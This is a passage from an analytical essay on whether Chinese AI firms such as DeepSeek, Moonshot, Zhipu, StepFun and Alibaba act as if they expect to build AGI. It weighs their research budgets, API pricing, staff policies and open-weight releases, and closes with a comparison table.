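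On 19 November 2026 Wu warned that Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and reduce its capital spending somewhat, according to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*. Three days earlier the United States had tightened its rules on selling advanced chips to data centres in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and on renting computing power to Chinese customers. A cut made because of these rules would not show that he had lost faith in the roadmap. He still expected the heaviest spending to come in 2027 and the first half of 2028, as the supply of Alibaba's own chips grows.

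The losses at Alibaba's laboratories are more relevant to AGI than the data centres. They came to 24.4 billion yuan in two quarters, more than seven times what Zhipu spent on research in all of 2025. But that figure also covers the Qwen app and Alibaba's office software, and Alibaba attributed the September loss partly to the cost of running the app. The company could also afford the losses, with 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of June.

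### Zhipu's research budget

Zhipu spends much less than Alibaba but far more relative to its revenue. For every yuan of revenue, it spent 1.5 yuan on research in 2022, 4.2 in 2023, 7.0 in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. The ratio fell in 2025 only because revenue more than doubled while research spending rose 45 percent.

Zhipu earned most of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own systems. It could have installed open models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which would have given customers a capable system and saved Zhipu most of the cost of training one. Its decision to keep training its own models is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than the spending ratio alone, which might only mean that it had few customers.

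Zhipu's research spending still has a good commercial explanation. Investors would hardly have valued the company at hundreds of times its revenue if it only installed other people's models, so the research helped Zhipu raise the money that paid for that research. Zhipu may also have expected its own models to bring in more revenue later, as they did when revenue quintupled in the first half of 2026. It clearly believed better models would be worth the cost, but it could have believed that without expecting them to become AGI.

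DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun had not published comparable accounts by early December 2026, so their record consists mostly of decisions.

### DeepSeek's prices

Liang Wenfeng described several of DeepSeek's sacrifices in the leaked meeting with investors. Outsiders can check some of them, such as its prices and open models. For others, including how its researchers spend their time, they have little evidence beyond his word.

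In the leaked transcript, he says that DeepSeek prices its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months. He calls this a reasonable profit and puts it at about sixfold. At that rate, a server would bring in six times its cost over five years, which matches his figure, but only 3.6 times over three years, the other lifetime he mentions. Neither calculation includes falling prices or the cost of research.

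An older estimate is similar. ChinaTalk notes that in February 2025 DeepSeek reported a 545 percent margin on its R1 model, or revenue of about six and a half times cost. But DeepSeek calculated this as if it had charged R1's full price for all use, so its real margin was lower.

Liang said DeepSeek's API price was not the most profitable one. He thought doubling it would hardly reduce use and would nearly double revenue. If he is right, DeepSeek is giving up almost half of what it could earn from the API. He also recalled that many employees cheered in the company's group chat after it cut the price of one model to a quarter of the original.

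DeepSeek's true sacrifice is probably smaller, because any cloud company can run its published models. Liang said these companies could not make a profit at DeepSeek's price because they could not run the models as cheaply. If DeepSeek charged enough to make a hundredfold profit, a competitor with 20 times its costs could undercut it. Economists call it limit pricing when a company keeps its price low enough that rivals have no reason to enter the market. A company interested only in profit might do the same, though perhaps at a somewhat higher price.

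The low price is also better evidence of generosity than of a belief in AGI, since someone can want cheap AI for everyone and still expect it to remain just a useful tool. Liang connects the price to AGI by arguing that restraint pleases his staff and holds the team together, which makes AGI more likely. That could well be true, but the price is then at best an indirect sign of a belief in AGI.

Even DeepSeek's eagerness to buy chips has a commercial reason. Liang told investors he would happily spend all the new money on chips within six months, because a bank deposit earns perhaps 2 percent while an Nvidia chip pays for itself in ten months.

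### DeepSeek's neglected users and free time

DeepSeek's treatment of consumers is harder to explain. Its chatbot became very popular early in 2025, while Chinese internet companies were fighting over users. Liang said DeepSeek could have spent heavily to compete with ByteDance, but chose not to. It made no effort to earn money from its new users and at one point hardly wanted to maintain the service, but the users stayed. Liang also said that the API needed only a few people to maintain it and had no sales staff or customer service.

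Thrift explains part of this. Liang called the consumer service a pure cost, and chips that answer free users' questions can't be used for research. DeepSeek could also have lost a contest with ByteDance and Tencent. But a founder who mainly wanted to be rich could have used the sudden fame to raise money at a high price in early 2025, when investors would have paid for the users alone. DeepSeek waited more than a year. Liang said he saw the existing opportunities as sesame seeds and AGI as a watermelon, so he took the opportunities within easy reach and passed up the rest. He also refused to make video generators, which he considered good business.

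He also told the investors that assigned work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. Assigned work includes anything that needs the whole company, such as preparing V4. In the remaining time, researchers choose their own problems, without performance targets, and can use the company's chips if there are enough. People seldom work overtime. Liang admitted that many of DeepSeek's products were incomplete and that the company had not gone back to finish them.

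Liang said that even in America an AI company spends little on salaries compared with chips, so the free time costs relatively little in wages. DeepSeek gives up more by leaving products unfinished. The policy may also be a cheap way to keep good researchers, and Liang called the team's stability DeepSeek's only core interest. A research laboratory with no opinion about AGI might have the same policy. But a company that cared mostly about next year's sales probably wouldn't, so the policy at least supports his claim that research comes first.

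### Moonshot drops its advertising, StepFun adds a phone

Moonshot spent heavily in 2024 to attract users to its Kimi chatbot. Caixin Global reported that the company cut its advertising in early 2025, after DeepSeek's success, and concentrated on the K2 model. Moonshot has not published its advertising budget, so the size of the cut is unknown.

Moonshot's cut to advertising is easy to explain. DeepSeek had just attracted a huge audience without trying, which made advertising an ordinary chatbot look like a waste of money, and ByteDance and Tencent could both outspend Moonshot. Its decision to put the savings into training a trillion-parameter model is more informative, because that was a risky investment for a start-up that had just fallen behind, at a time when DeepSeek was giving away an excellent model.

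Yang Zhilin had argued in 2024 that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. When he had to choose a year later, he was willing to lose users to build a better model. Either he no longer thought he needed so much of their data, or the argument had partly been a justification for the app. Moonshot's later revenue growth suggests that the choice was also good for business, but he could not have been sure of that at the time.

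StepFun's decisions are more ambiguous. It closed its role-playing app in 2025, which looks like dropping a distraction from AGI. But the app had failed to improve the models, which also made it worth less commercially, so any start-up might have closed it.

Most of StepFun's additions, such as the phone, the small models for devices and the work for financial companies, have a clear commercial purpose. The devices could eventually help train Jiang Daxin's agents, but selling phones will take money and attention from training for years before anyone can tell whether the devices help. The best evidence of StepFun's conviction is still its decision, within a year of its founding, to train a trillion-parameter model.

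### Two companies that stopped

The five companies are a biased sample because they all still say they are building AGI. A test of how much that statement predicts must also include companies that said it and later changed course.

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to make AGI accessible and beneficial to everyone. The company trained its own Yi models and published some of them openly. In January 2025 it set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and much of its pretraining team moved there. Lee said that month that 01.AI would no longer pursue the very largest models. By March the company had stopped pretraining and was selling business systems built on DeepSeek's models.

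Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan in the same year and also spoke of AGI. Baichuan quickly released several general-purpose models, then narrowed its work to medicine. In August 2025 it released Baichuan-M2, a medical model it made by further training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Wang presented medicine as a route to AGI, but Baichuan was no longer trying to pretrain a leading general model.

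Two of the six start-ups discussed here had left the race within about two years. All six had talked about AGI in 2023, so an investor could not have predicted from their mission statements which two would leave. The share that left would probably be higher if the count included companies that closed or were never well known.

Lee and Wang may still have been sincere, since a founder can believe in AGI and conclude that somebody else will build it. Pretraining had become very expensive, and once DeepSeek and Alibaba were giving away strong models, a smaller company had less reason to train its own. A mission statement may honestly describe what a founder wants and still be little help in predicting what the company will do when money runs short.

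Likewise, the companies that kept training did not necessarily have stronger convictions. Moonshot is the most useful comparison because it faced nearly the same circumstances as 01.AI in early 2025 and chose to keep pretraining, but it had also raised much more money. A company that kept training when it could barely afford to would be better evidence of conviction, and Zhipu before its stock-market listing probably comes closest.

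### Why they give models away

All five companies have published model weights for anyone to use, but this alone doesn't prove idealism. Liang described openness as part of DeepSeek's vision and said it motivates his staff. DeepSeek also offers to help competitors reproduce its work. ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek earns no licence fees from the many businesses that run its models on their own machines. According to TechNode, DeepSeek plans to keep publishing its strongest models and to use the same versions itself.

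But Liang also gave investors a commercial argument. AI might eventually account for 10 or 20 percent of the economy, he said, and no company could keep all of that for itself. A company that wanted 5 percent would lose to one willing to accept 1 percent, which would lose to one willing to accept 0.1 percent, until the share was too small to sustain a business. So a company does better to limit its gains from the start. This is an argument about price competition, and it could persuade someone who isn't idealistic.

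Alibaba's reason for publishing weights is simpler. Developers who build on its models may rent its computers, as Wu implied by comparing Qwen with Android. The company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026. It then launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, Bloomberg reported. This is what one would expect if Alibaba publishes models only when doing so helps sales.

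Releasing open weights may show idealism, but it is very weak evidence that a company expects to build AGI. A founder who expects to build a machine that can do almost any job has a strong reason to keep it private, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk about AGI at least as much, keep their best models closed. 01.AI and Baichuan also published models in 2023 and then gave up frontier pretraining. DeepSeek would sacrifice a lot by keeping its promise to stay open only if it built a model far ahead of everyone else's, which it has not yet done.

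### Which acts are hard to explain without the belief

In the table, an act counts as hard to explain if it looked like poor business at the time. None of these acts shows when a company expects AGI, and a strong belief in better models could explain most of them.

| Company | Hard to explain without the belief | Easy to explain without it | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Neglecting a hugely popular app; not raising money at the height of its fame; refusing profitable video work; half of staff time left free, if Liang's account is accurate | Buying chips; low API prices, at least in part; open weights | Fairly strong |
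| Moonshot AI | Training a trillion-parameter model after falling behind, when strong open models were available | Cutting advertising; open weights | Moderate |
| Zhipu AI | Spending four to seven times its revenue on research while it could have installed other companies' models | Research that raised its value to investors; open weights | Moderate |
| StepFun | Training a trillion-parameter model within a year of its founding | Closing the role-playing app; selling phones, device models and financial services; open weights | Weak to moderate |
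| Alibaba | Perhaps part of the laboratories' losses | Data centres; chips; the Qwen app; open weights | Weak |
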